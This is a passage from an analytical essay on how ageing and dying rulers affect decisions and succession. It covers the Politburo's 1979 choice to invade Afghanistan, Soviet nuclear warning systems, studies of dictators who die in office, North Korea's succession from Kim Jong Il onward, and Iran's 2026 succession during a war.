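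The Politburo did not act on Taraki's murder at once. On 29 October, three weeks later, the four men who had written the April report advised their colleagues to go on working with Amin. They called him brutal and treacherous, but they thought his need for Soviet supplies gave them some hold over him. They recommended limited arms deliveries and a friendly answer to his request to visit Moscow, and they promised new proposals if he began to turn against the Soviet Union. The murder had made Amin unacceptable to Brezhnev, but it was not enough to persuade the others that he was dangerous.

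### Andropov's letter and the December meetings

In early December Andropov wrote to Brezhnev that Amin might be moving towards the West and was hiding his contacts with an American diplomat. Exiled Afghan communists led by Babrak Karmal had a plan to overthrow Amin and wanted Soviet help. Andropov thought the Soviet units already in Afghanistan could carry it out, but suggested placing more troops near the border in case something went wrong. The letter is known only because Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, copied it by hand in the Kremlin archive in 1995. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, Ustinov agreed with Andropov about removing Amin but insisted on sending about 75,000 soldiers.

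The decision then moved quickly through a series of small meetings.

1. On 6 December the Politburo approved sending a special unit of about 500 men. Amin had asked for Soviet soldiers to guard his residence, so he welcomed some of the men who would later attack it.

2. On 8 December Andropov, Ustinov, Gromyko and Suslov met in Brezhnev's office. Andropov and Ustinov argued that the CIA wanted to build a "new Great Ottoman Empire" that would include southern Soviet republics, that American missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the Soviet space centre at Baikonur, and that other countries could make nuclear weapons with Afghan uranium. The group decided to prepare two ways of replacing Amin with Karmal, one using KGB agents and the other using troops.

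3. On 10 December Ustinov ordered Ogarkov to get 75,000 to 80,000 men ready. Ogarkov called the plan "reckless" and said that such a force could not stabilize the country. Ustinov asked whether he meant to teach the Politburo its business.

4. Ogarkov repeated his objections in front of Brezhnev, on 10 or 11 December. He warned that Afghans had never tolerated foreign soldiers and that the invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union. Andropov told him: "You were invited here not so that we could hear your opinion". Brezhnev's recorded contribution was that they should support Andropov.

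5. On 12 December Chernenko wrote out a one-page resolution by hand, so that not even a typist would see it. It approved the "measures" proposed by Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko concerning the situation in "A".

Historians disagree about what happened on 12 December, but in all their versions about six men made the decision and the rest agreed afterwards. The resolution has eleven names at the top, including Ponomarev's, though he later said that the others had made the decision without him. Gregory, in *Invading Afghanistan*, places the meeting at Brezhnev's country house and thinks Andropov may have been absent, while the National Security Archive places it in Brezhnev's office with Andropov present. Some members signed as late as 26 December, the day after the first large units had entered Afghanistan. Lyakhovskiy suggests that the resolution at first covered only a coup by the forces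 already in Kabul, and that the order to invade came later, by word of mouth.

On 27 December Soviet special forces stormed Amin's palace and killed him.

### How age and illness may have mattered

Gregory blames an "increasingly paranoid and suspicious gerontocracy", and Garner, in *Why the USSR Sent Troops into Kabul in December 1979*, lists an ageing and paranoid leadership among the causes. Neither phrase explains how age changed the decision. It could plausibly have done so in several ways, and the evidence for them varies widely.

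According to Lyakhovskiy, Brezhnev's illness led Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Ponomarev to handle every major foreign question in the 1970s and bring him agreed proposals. In March 1979, more than a dozen people still debated their views for three days. In December there was no such debate, and even Ponomarev, whose specialists thought an invasion was stupid, dropped out of the key meetings. But a leak would have warned Amin, so healthy leaders planning the coup would have kept the group small too.

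Illness also kept Kosygin out of the decision to invade. He had led the resistance to sending troops in March and still opposed it, and on 11 December he asked Ogarkov to try to change Ustinov's mind. He did not attend the meeting on 12 December, and his signature is missing from the resolution, because he was in hospital, according to Gromyko's deputy, Georgy Kornienko. His vote would not have stopped Brezhnev and Andropov, but he could have forced them to answer objections that they had raised themselves in March.

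Brezhnev was in no state to test Andropov's claims, and nobody else in the room was likely to. An account on Taand holds that Andropov controlled the information that reached Brezhnev, who was ill for most of 1979. For example, Andropov presented Amin's contacts with the Americans as secret, but Amin's 40-minute meeting on 27 October with Archer Blood, the acting head of the American embassy, was the first item on that day's Kabul news. Only what the two men had said was private, and Blood's report to Washington suggests that he expected little to come of the meeting. A leader with the energy to question his KGB chief could have asked for evidence of a betrayal.

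A healthier leader might still have received bad advice. Lyakhovskiy describes a system in which officials reported whatever fitted their superiors' opinions. On 12 December General Vasily Zaplatin, an adviser to the Afghan army, told Ustinov that a KGB cable from Kabul exaggerated the danger and that someone should check its sources. Ustinov, who was 71 but mentally fit, answered that it was too late. The participants in a 1995 conference of Soviet and American veterans, summarized by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed faulty intelligence and excessive secrecy as well as "a paralyzed leadership".

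Brezhnev's attachment to Taraki is well documented, but its connection with his age is weak. He reacted to an insult to his own authority, as a leader of 50 might have done. Chazov presents the outburst as an exception to Brezhnev's decline, because Brezhnev dealt with Taraki's murder vigorously. In his weakened state, Brezhnev may have thought more about people and less about strategy, but that is a guess.

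Finally, the men around Brezhnev had the succession to think about. Andropov had promised to protect Taraki and failed, and according to Lyakhovskiy, Brezhnev let him know he was displeased. Removing Amin was a way to recover Brezhnev's trust, which mattered to anyone who hoped to succeed him. Opposing a project Brezhnev favoured could end a career. Ogarkov later lost his post, and Ustinov sent another sceptical general, Ivan Pavlovsky, into retirement. Career concerns better explain why people kept quiet than why Andropov wanted an invasion, and the evidence that he was thinking about the succession is only circumstantial.

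The leaders' short time horizon is a poor explanation for the invasion, because they expected a short war. Leonid Zamyatin, a senior party official, recalled Ustinov's assurance that the troops would be home within three or four months. Gregory notes that the men who made the decision would not be around to deal with its long-term consequences, and of the six at the centre of it, only Gromyko lived to see the last troops leave in February 1989. But they did not knowingly accept those consequences in exchange for a quick success.

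Age alone cannot explain why the Politburo changed its decision between March and December, because everyone involved was only nine months older. It also cannot explain Brezhnev's decisions on Czechoslovakia and Poland. In August 1968, when he was 61 and healthy, he sent a much larger army into Czechoslovakia to replace a communist leadership he distrusted. In December 1981, when he was almost 75 and much weaker, the Politburo decided against sending troops to Poland, even if the Solidarity trade union movement took power there. By then the same men had learned from Afghanistan how damaging an invasion could be.

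The younger generals opposed the invasion. Ogarkov and his deputy Valentin Varennikov, who was 55, signed a written protest. This fits the idea that a younger leadership would have stayed out, but the generals also knew more than the politicians about fighting in mountains and would have had to do the fighting. Kosygin also sided with the generals, though he was older than any of the three main advocates of the invasion.

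### Rival explanations

Most historians who have used the archives think the Soviet leaders invaded mainly because they feared Amin would change sides. The National Security Archive takes this view, as does Braithwaite, who thinks they were planning for the worst case on their southern border. Anwar Sadat of Egypt had set a recent precedent when he expelled thousands of Soviet advisers in 1972 and later became one of the largest recipients of American aid. The United States had also just lost Iran as an ally, along with the listening posts it used there to follow Soviet missile tests, and might want to replace them.

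This explanation fits the timing better than any other. In March the Politburo was deciding whether to save a loyal but unpopular government from its own people, but by December it was deciding whether to remove a leader who might hand the country to an enemy. The fear that Amin would defect was probably unfounded. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA at the time, said in 1995 that Afghanistan had been a low priority. Amin had also asked for Soviet troops seven times since deposing Taraki, which he was unlikely to do if he was planning to defect. But he had studied in New York and wanted better relations with Washington, and that was enough to alarm Soviet leaders who had watched Egypt change sides.

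On the same day as the handwritten resolution, NATO's ministers approved the deployment in Western Europe of new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory. Lyakhovskiy calls this the final factor in the decision to invade. That is doubtful, because Ustinov had told Ogarkov two days earlier to prepare the troops. Lyakhovskiy also writes that Ustinov returned from the decisive meeting during a conversation that began on the morning of the resolution, so the news from Brussels may not have reached Moscow in time to affect the decision.

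NATO's decision could still have mattered because the Soviet leaders expected it. In March Gromyko had mainly argued that an invasion would ruin relations with the West. By December the American Senate had still not ratified SALT II, and the missiles were coming. Editors at the Wilson Center, which published many of the Soviet documents, suggest that Gromyko and others may have felt they had less to lose. Kornienko likewise thought that Gromyko had given up on the Americans. But the Soviet leaders still had something to lose, since on 6 December Carter's national security adviser was discussing with Dobrynin a visit by Brezhnev to the United States in July 1980.

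Gromyko later explained the invasion in terms of doctrine and treaty obligations, writing that the Soviet Union had a duty to defend the Afghan revolution and had signed a friendship treaty with Kabul in December 1978. Andropov and Gromyko had taken a similar line with the party's Central Committee on 31 December 1979 in *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan*, which accused Amin of bringing the country to a crisis. Doctrine probably made it hard for them to accept the loss of a communist state, but it did not require them to invade. In March 1979 Andropov had used Lenin's teaching to argue that Afghanistan was not ready for socialism and that Soviet troops should stay out.

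The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky thought the invasion needed no explanation because the Soviet Union had always expanded wherever it could. Carter's adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the Soviets wanted access to the Indian Ocean. The refusal in March counts against both views, because an expansionist leadership would hardly have turned down an invitation. Braithwaite's *Russians in Afghanistan part I*, published by openDemocracy, describes leaders "driven step by step, mostly against their will" by ignorance, poor intelligence and the pressure of events.

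The most convincing account combines several of these causes. Soviet leaders feared losing Afghanistan to the Americans, the decline of détente meant that an invasion would do less harm to relations with the West, and Taraki's murder persuaded Brezhnev. Brezhnev's illness probably made a bad decision easier to take, but it was not the reason for the decision. It helped Andropov and Ustinov get their plan through without the kind of argument that had stopped a similar one in March.

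### Three dead general secretaries in 28 months

The Soviet leaders quickly grew disenchanted with the invasion, according to the historian Odd Arne Westad's reading of the Russian documents, which appears in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016) contains minutes of a Politburo meeting in early 1983 at which Andropov, by then general secretary, chaired a discussion of a possible withdrawal, but no withdrawal followed.

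Suslov died in January 1982 and Brezhnev on 10 November. Andropov succeeded him at 68, but his kidneys failed within a few months, and he governed from a hospital room from the autumn of 1983 until his death on 9 February 1984. The Politburo then chose Chernenko, who was 72 and already struggling to breathe because of emphysema. A weak leader threatened nobody's position, which is one reason an elite may prefer an old one. Ustinov died in December 1984 and Chernenko on 10 March 1985. The next day the Politburo chose Gorbachev, who was 54.

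Gorbachev, who was young and healthy, took almost four years to bring the army home, and the fighting grew heavier in his first year. Like his older predecessors, he worried about what a defeat would do to the country's reputation among its allies. His record is evidence against the idea that the old leaders prolonged the war because they were too tired or stubborn to end it.

### RYAN and Perimeter

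In these years the Soviet Union also developed two systems to deal with a possible American nuclear attack. In May 1981 Andropov told a conference of KGB officers, with Brezhnev present, about a new intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It was meant to discover in time whether the United States was preparing a surprise strike. KGB officers in Western capitals had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries, unusual blood drives and the movements of senior officials.

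The KGB used a computer model to estimate the danger. According to a 1990 study for the American president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, the model combined about 40,000 military, economic and political measures to score Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. The KGB regarded a Soviet score of 60 to 70 as safe. If the score fell below 40, the KGB would have to warn the political leaders that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. In 1984 the score was about 45.

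Such a precise number hid how poor some of the information was. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then took the reports as a reason to ask for more. The KGB's reporting from Kabul in 1979 had been flawed in the same way.

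RYAN can be explained without the leaders' frailty. Andropov announced it almost two years before his kidneys failed, when the United States was arming quickly and planned to station missiles within minutes' flight of Soviet targets. His age may still have mattered, because he and his colleagues were adults when Germany attacked without warning in June 1941, which gave them a strong reason to fear a surprise attack. This effect of their generation would have been the same if they had all been healthy.

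Perimeter was a command system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. It was only partly automatic.

1. In a crisis, the leaders or the General Staff would switch the system on.

2. Sensors would look for the light, radiation and ground tremors of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

3. The system would check whether it could still communicate with the high command.

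4. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch special rockets. These would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The Soviet government ordered the development of Perimeter in August 1974, more than eight years before the run of leaders' deaths began. This suggests that it was not meant as a substitute for a leader too ill to decide, even though it entered service in January 1985, two months before Chernenko died. A healthy leader could also have died in the first minutes of a war. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, thought Perimeter also gave a leader less reason to fire at the first uncertain warning, because he knew that retaliation would follow even if he was killed.

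## What happens when rulers die in office, and North Korea's succession of 2008–2013

The Soviet Union replaced three dead leaders in 28 months without a coup or an uprising, because the Politburo was used to choosing a general secretary. Many dictators have no such committee, or have made sure it cannot act without them. Their supporters have to guess who will rule next, and the dictator has to decide whether to name a successor.

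### The crown-prince problem

A ruler who names no heir gives his supporters little reason to stay loyal once he is ill. In the earlier example, the ruler had an even chance of dying and his successor would keep only 10 percent of his supporters, so a loyal supporter had a 55 percent chance of keeping his place. If the ruler names an heir who would keep 80 percent of them, that chance rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90 percent.

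But an heir has the motive and the means to replace the ruler, a danger the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem in 1952. According to *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014), the economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1987 that a ruler could reduce the problem by choosing a much younger heir, such as a son, who has time to wait.

An heir close to the ruler's age has more reason to attempt a coup than a much younger one. Suppose the ruler is 60 and everyone in the family lives to 75. A son of 30 would reign for 30 years if he waits and 45 if he seizes power now. If a failed coup means he never takes the throne, he should try only if his chance of success is above two in three. A brother of 58 would reign for 2 years if he waits and 17 if he seizes power now, so he should try if his chance is above about one in eight.

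Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits automatically, which gives supporters a known heir who is usually young. Kokkonen and Sundell compared it with two other succession rules in a study of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In elective monarchies, the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the ruler's eldest brother inherited ahead of the ruler's sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

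| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap to the successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

When Kokkonen and Sundell compared only different periods within the same state, the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison helps address the concern that primogeniture looks protective only because strong kings were the ones able to impose it. The risk was highest under agnatic seniority, and they conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear successor than with one close to his own age.

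They also found that kings succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence because the deposition may have determined the successor, since a usurper seldom hands the crown to his victim's son.

Primogeniture sometimes put a child or an incompetent ruler on the throne. In the 11th and 12th centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states that used it than in states that did not, and the pattern reversed only later. Its long-run benefits seem to have outweighed these drawbacks. Ten of the 19 states that always used primogeniture were still independent in 1800, compared with none of the 11 that always used other rules. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which discusses a later book from the same research, reports that primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars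 when a monarch died.

The president of a republic cannot openly announce that his eldest son will inherit power, but some have arranged it. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, studied 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. If a party had chosen a ruler before, the next one usually came from the party. Without that precedent, the elite tended to accept a son whom the ruler had prepared, because the alternative was a struggle that most of them could lose. The Duvaliers in Haiti and the Somozas in Nicaragua passed on power this way.

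### Most dictatorships outlive the dictator

A dictator's natural death rarely brings down his regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The figures below come from their summary, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016).

| | After a natural death | After other changes of leader |
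|---|---|---|
| Regime in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6% | 32% |

The comparison makes natural death look less harmful than it is. The other changes of leader include coups and revolts, in which the regime often falls along with the ruler. Dictators who die in office have also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who leave in other ways, so their regimes have already proved durable.

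The risk is higher where one man holds all the power. About 22 percent of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of those with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession. Even a personalist regime usually survives if its leader dies of natural causes. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023) put the share at around 80 percent, and said that after 20 years in power, death is the most likely way for a personalist ruler to leave office. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist regimes tend to fall with their leader, but that finding covers every kind of exit, including overthrow.

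An ageing ruler may be more likely to lose power before he dies than his regime is to become unstable afterwards. In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz named Zimbabwe as a country at risk of instability if its 92-year-old president, Robert Mugabe, died in office. In November 2017 Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, apparently so that his wife could succeed him, and the army forced him out within weeks. Studies of natural deaths in office leave out rulers like Mugabe, whose colleagues remove them before they die.

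### Sudden deaths as natural experiments

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to test whether individual leaders affect economic growth. Elections and coups often happen because a country is already changing, whereas the timing of a death from natural causes or an accident is mostly luck. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after 57 such deaths since 1945, leaving out the year of each death so that the immediate turmoil would not affect the result.

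Growth varies from year to year under any leader, so the researchers had to ask whether it changed more than usual. Their measure is

J = average of (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T),

where PRE and POST are average growth before and after the death, σ² is the normal yearly variance of growth in that country, and T is five years. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. It was 1.31 for all 57 deaths and 1.62 for autocrats. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

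The extra variation gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. If a successor's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's, and σ is a typical 6 percentage points, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by √(0.31 × 36 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without parties or a legislature, which supports the view that a ruler's personal traits matter most when no one can check his power.

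Growth was as likely to fall after a death as to rise. In China it averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, but other countries lost a good leader and grew more slowly. The leader's age did not predict whether growth would rise or fall. If old rulers usually neglected the economy, as Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's study suggests, their deaths should have brought larger improvements than the deaths of younger rulers. However, 57 deaths may be too few to reveal such a difference. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they warn that wars are too rare for their sample to rule out such a change.

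Their second study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007, published in a journal in 2009), compares leaders killed by assassins with leaders who survived attempts. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. Jones and Olken searched newspapers for attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. The main analysis uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker used a weapon, such as by firing a gun or setting off a bomb. Assassins often strike during a crisis, but countries where they succeeded looked much like countries where they failed, apart from differences in population.

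A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and there were still signs of the effect ten years later. Killing a democratic leader did not change a country's institutions. Small conflicts became more intense after successful assassinations, while there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner.

So one autocrat's survival can change a country's direction, even though natural deaths seldom end a regime. One possible reason for the difference is that the people around a sick old ruler have time to agree on a successor before he dies, whereas an assassination comes without warning.

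### Why an elite might prefer an old ruler

Opponents of an old dictator may also prefer to wait. Magni Berton and Panel's finding that rebellion is rarer under older dictators began as a working paper, *Elderhood and compliance* (2014), which covers 171 outbreaks of civil conflict in 149 countries between 1946 and 2001, excluding separatist wars. The paper traces the effect to autocracies without a ruling party, a junta or a royal family. In these countries, each extra year of the leader's age lowered the odds of a conflict by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The odds would therefore be between 45 and 66 percent lower under a leader of 70 than under one of 50. The estimates account for the leader's time in office, so the result is not simply an effect of long rule.

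The leader's age made no difference under military or single-party rule, where colleagues can replace him. In one version of the analysis, monarchies had more conflict under older rulers. Only six conflicts broke out in monarchies, too few to support much of a conclusion, but five of them began in years when the ruler changed. Princes fighting over the succession could explain this.

If an old ruler's opponents can count on his dying soon, so can his allies. Magni Berton and Panel (2017), in *Strategic gerontocracy*, use this to explain why elites choose old men. Their 2021 review, *Gerontocracy in a comparative perspective*, rejects the idea that older leaders govern better. It argues that autocratic elites, who do not know how a new ruler will treat them, pick old men because a short reign limits the damage from a bad choice. Cardinals, for example, cannot dismiss a pope, and since 1503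 they have elected men aged 64 on average, who have reigned for about ten years. American voters, who can remove a president after four years, have chosen men of about 55.

The ages in the working paper fit the argument less well. Leaders averaged 59 in both democracies and weakly institutionalized autocracies, but the autocrats had been in office longer. Subtracting time in office suggests that the autocrats took power at about 53 and democratic leaders at about 56. In single-party states, where colleagues should have the most say, the figure is 48. These averages count every year of a long reign, so they give extra weight to rulers who started young. They still suggest that elites often do not get the old ruler they might prefer, because many dictators seize power instead of waiting to be chosen.

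Strategic gerontocracy also affects how to read the statistics on age and war. If an elite chooses an old man because he is weak, as the Politburo may have done with Chernenko, his caution could reflect why he was chosen rather than his age. This selection effect could partly explain the lower risk of disputes that Horowitz and colleagues found under old personalist rulers, but only for those who owed their position to an elite.

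### North Korea: from the stroke to the execution

North Korea is the only country where a father has passed nuclear weapons to his son. Its ruler, Kim Jong Il, had a stroke in August 2008, when he was 66 or 67, and missed the parade for the country's 60th anniversary that September. François-Xavier Roux, a French neurosurgeon who treated him, later confirmed that Kim's life had been in danger. Kim's father had spent about 20 years preparing him for power, but Kim had not publicly named an heir.

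Kim Jong Il passed over his eldest son and chose the youngest, Kim Jong Un, who was about 25 when South Korean media reported the decision in January 2009. He also promoted his brother-in-law, Jang Song Thaek, apparently to guide his son. By Tullock's reasoning, the son was a safe choice because he was about 40 years younger than his father and had no following of his own. Jang was only about five years younger than Kim Jong Il and had decades of connections.

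| Date | Weapons and attacks | Succession |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test, with a very small yield | No heir named |
| April–May 2009 | Long-range rocket launch and second nuclear test | Kim Jong Un chosen, but not announced |
| March 2010 | Sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 | Still not announced |
| September 2010 | – | Kim Jong Un becomes a general and a vice-chairman of the party's military commission |
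| November 2010 | Shelling of Yeonpyeong Island, killing four | First weeks as the public heir |
| December 2011 | – | Kim Jong Il dies; his son takes over at 27 |
| February–April 2012 | Promise to stop testing, then a failed rocket launch | Kim Jong Un takes the top party post |
| December 2012–February 2013 | Satellite launch and third nuclear test | First full year in power |
| December 2013 | – | Execution of Jang |

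The succession could explain these events in two ways. Kim Jong Il might have hurried to leave his son a working bomb, or he might have wanted to give his son, who was young and unknown, a military reputation. The timing fits both explanations. In January 2012 state television claimed that Kim Jong Un had been at the control centre for the 2009 rocket launch and had been ready to go to war if anyone shot the rocket down. This supports the second explanation only weakly, because a new ruler's propagandists would have connected him with recent successes whatever the reasons for the launch.

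### A weapons programme on its own schedule

The nuclear programme was decades old when Kim had his stroke, and there were technical reasons to continue it. The first test in 2006 produced less than a kiloton, far below what its designers probably wanted, so they needed another test. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium-enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Its engineers seem to have installed them after April 2009, which could be a sign of haste, but they must have spent years acquiring and testing the technology.

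North Korea's first three nuclear tests, in 2006, 2009 and 2013, also followed the same diplomatic pattern. Each time, the country launched a long-range rocket, the United Nations Security Council condemned or punished it, and a nuclear test followed within three months. In 2006 Kim Jong Il had no public heir and had not yet had his stroke. In 2009 he was preparing his son to succeed him, and by 2013 the son was in charge. Because the pattern was the same each time, the succession is a poor explanation for it.

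The gaps between tests support the same conclusion. The second test came 31 months after the first, and the third came 45 months after the second. The 45-month gap, which includes Kim Jong Il's death, is the longest between any of the six tests up to 2017. Testing was fastest in 2016 and 2017, with three tests in 20 months, when Kim Jong Un had already removed his main rivals. Bak argues that conflict is most likely in the middle of an autocrat's rule, after the early power struggle and before power starts to shift to a successor. The timing of the tests fits that argument better than the idea that a succession makes rulers reckless.

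North Korea's previous succession coincided with nuclear restraint. Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, and in October his son's government agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. Ten weeks after his own father's death, Kim Jong Un also promised a pause, but he broke the agreement with a rocket launch in April 2012. The launch came two days before the centenary of his grandfather's birth, so in this case the dynasty's need for a celebration probably did affect the date.

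The succession may explain more about the two attacks of 2010, the sinking of the *Cheonan* and the shelling of Yeonpyeong, because they served no technical purpose. Yet both took place near a sea border that the North does not accept, where the two navies had fought in 1999 and 2002. In November 2009 a South Korean ship badly damaged a northern patrol boat there, which gave the North a motive for revenge against the *Cheonan*. South Korea's government had also cut back aid since 2008. An investigation led by South Korea blamed a northern torpedo for the sinking, but the North denies responsibility. It admitted shelling Yeonpyeong and said it was answering a South Korean artillery exercise. Nobody outside the North Korean leadership knows whether Kim Jong Il had his son in mind when he approved the attacks.

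An heir could also have made Kim Jong Il more careful. A dying ruler who cares about his son's reign plans beyond his own death, so he should avoid a war that could end the dynasty. He might still accept a limited attack if he expects the other side not to escalate. The events of 2010 are consistent with that, but they were dangerous. When the North shelled Yeonpyeong, South Korea fired back and might have done more.

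Jang's execution fits the succession explanation much better than the weapons tests do. In December 2013 the regime had him arrested at a party meeting, and four days later a military court sentenced him to death for planning a coup. The published verdict also accused him of clapping half-heartedly when Kim Jong Un received his military post in 2010. Outsiders cannot tell whether the plot was real, but Kim had reason to fear Jang either way. Jang was 67 and Kim, his nephew, was 29, so Jang could not expect to gain power by waiting.

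### Kim Jong Un's daughter

Kim Jong Un is about 42 and already seems to be preparing an heir. In April 2026, South Korea's National Intelligence Service concluded that his daughter, who is about 13 and reportedly named Kim Ju Ae, appeared to be next in line. In September it said she was effectively at the stage of being chosen, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정원 “김주애 사실상 후계자 내정 단계”* (2026). North Korean media had shown her shooting and driving a new tank. By October the agency was calling her the designated successor and saw an effort to present her as a future military leader with a role in nuclear and missile affairs, according to *N. Korea builds ‘military leader' narrative around Kim Ju-ae* (Jung, 2026).

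Her position is less certain than these statements suggest. North Korea has not announced an heir, and all three of its rulers have been men. ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026) reports doubts that elderly officials would obey a woman, and the view that Kim is too young to name a successor without weakening himself. The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026) reports that South Korea's intelligence service told parliament in December that she has a younger sibling of unknown sex. The service is still checking whether she has an older brother, but thinks he could not succeed Kim even if he exists. It has missed important news from Pyongyang before. It appears to have learned of Kim Jong Il's death from North Korean television, two days after he died.

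By Tullock's reasoning, a child is the safest heir, because a child has no army officers loyal to her and can wait for decades. Kim Jong Un's daughter will reach 27, the age at which he took power, in about 2040, when he will be 56. If he dies much sooner, an adult, perhaps his sister Kim Yo Jong, will have to govern in her name. That person would be in much the same position as Jang in 2011, with real power for a few years and good reason to fear the day the heir no longer needs help.

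## Iran since February 2026: a son succeeds his father during a war

An American and Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and a body of clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him about a week later. The supreme leader commands the armed forces and has the final say on nuclear policy. Khamenei was 86, had held the post since 1989 and had never publicly named an heir, whereas Kim Jong Il had three years after his stroke to prepare his son for power.

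Under Ali Khamenei, Iran observed his religious ruling against nuclear weapons and a 2,000-kilometre cap on the range of its missiles. Both limits depended largely on his authority. By December 2026 the government had not revoked the ruling, but the armed forces had announced the end of the cap. The succession might explain the change, but so might the war, which began on the day he died.

| Date in 2026 | War and succession | Limits on weapons |
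|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Iran prepares for a third round of indirect talks with the United States | Iranian media quote the foreign minister as saying that Iran keeps to the range cap |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack; Ali Khamenei dies | – |
| About 8 March | Mojtaba Khamenei becomes supreme leader | – |
| 20 March | The war is at its height | Iran reportedly fires two missiles towards a base 4,000 km away |
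| 18 June | Iran and the United States sign a memorandum on ending the war | – |
| 17 August | The 60 days set aside for a final agreement run out | – |
| 19 September | Mediators are still consulting both sides | Iran's top security official says the nuclear ruling still applies |
| 31 October | The leader's office publishes an order to retaliate without geographical limit | The same official says there is no new decision on nuclear weapons |
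| 7 November | The American blockade of Iranian ports continues | The Revolutionary Guards say the range cap has gone |
| 23 November | – | The foreign ministry says Iran has not decided whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

### A leader nobody has seen

The Assembly of Experts, 88 clerics whom voters elect every eight years, chooses the supreme leader. The leader has some influence over its membership, because he appoints the clerics on the council that decides who may stand for election. On 3 March Israeli air strikes destroyed the building where the Assembly normally meets. Members said enough of them took part for the choice to be valid. But it was unclear who was present or how they decided, according to Phenomenal World's *War and Succession* (2026), which is critical of both the war and the regime.

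The choice was awkward for a republic whose founders had overthrown a king. Vatanka (2026), in *Iran, Mojtaba and the future of the Islamic Republic*, points out that supreme authority had not passed from father to son since the 1979 revolution. The revolution's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, had condemned monarchy as un-Islamic and rejected the idea of his own son succeeding him. *The New York Times* reported that Ali Khamenei had left a will ruling out hereditary succession.

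The war made Mojtaba a stronger candidate. The strike that killed his father also injured Mojtaba and killed his wife and son, and official media presented him as a wounded veteran. With the country at war, it would also have been hard to choose someone like Hassan Rouhani, the former president who negotiated a nuclear agreement with the West in 2015. Mojtaba was the preferred candidate of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that controls Iran's missiles and answers to the supreme leader, not the elected president. He had served briefly with one of their units during the war with Iraq in the 1980s.

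The new supreme leader has not appeared in public since the strike. He did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies, according to the Reuters report *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). Israeli officials say he is badly wounded, Perry (2026) reports in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, an article from the Israeli outlet Ynet. Israel has an interest in making him look weak, but Iran has not released a recording that would disprove the claim.

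Observers disagree about who makes the decisions. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026), an opinion essay by an analyst at the International Crisis Group, argues that Mojtaba is consolidating power. In August Mojtaba put Mohsen Rezaei in charge of the Supreme National Security Council, and Rezaei now represents him on matters of war and peace. The former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures in Perry's article think the Guards may dominate the main decisions. Rezaei's appointment fits both views, because Mojtaba chose him and he commanded the Guards in the 1980s. Rezaei, who presents Iran's terms to the world, is 72, 15 years older than Mojtaba.

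As of December 2026, Mojtaba holds the office, while Rezaei and the Guards' commanders exercise much of its power in public. Outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, he overrules them. His office has publicized only one meeting between him and his commanders, and it gave no date, place or picture.

### The ruling against nuclear weapons

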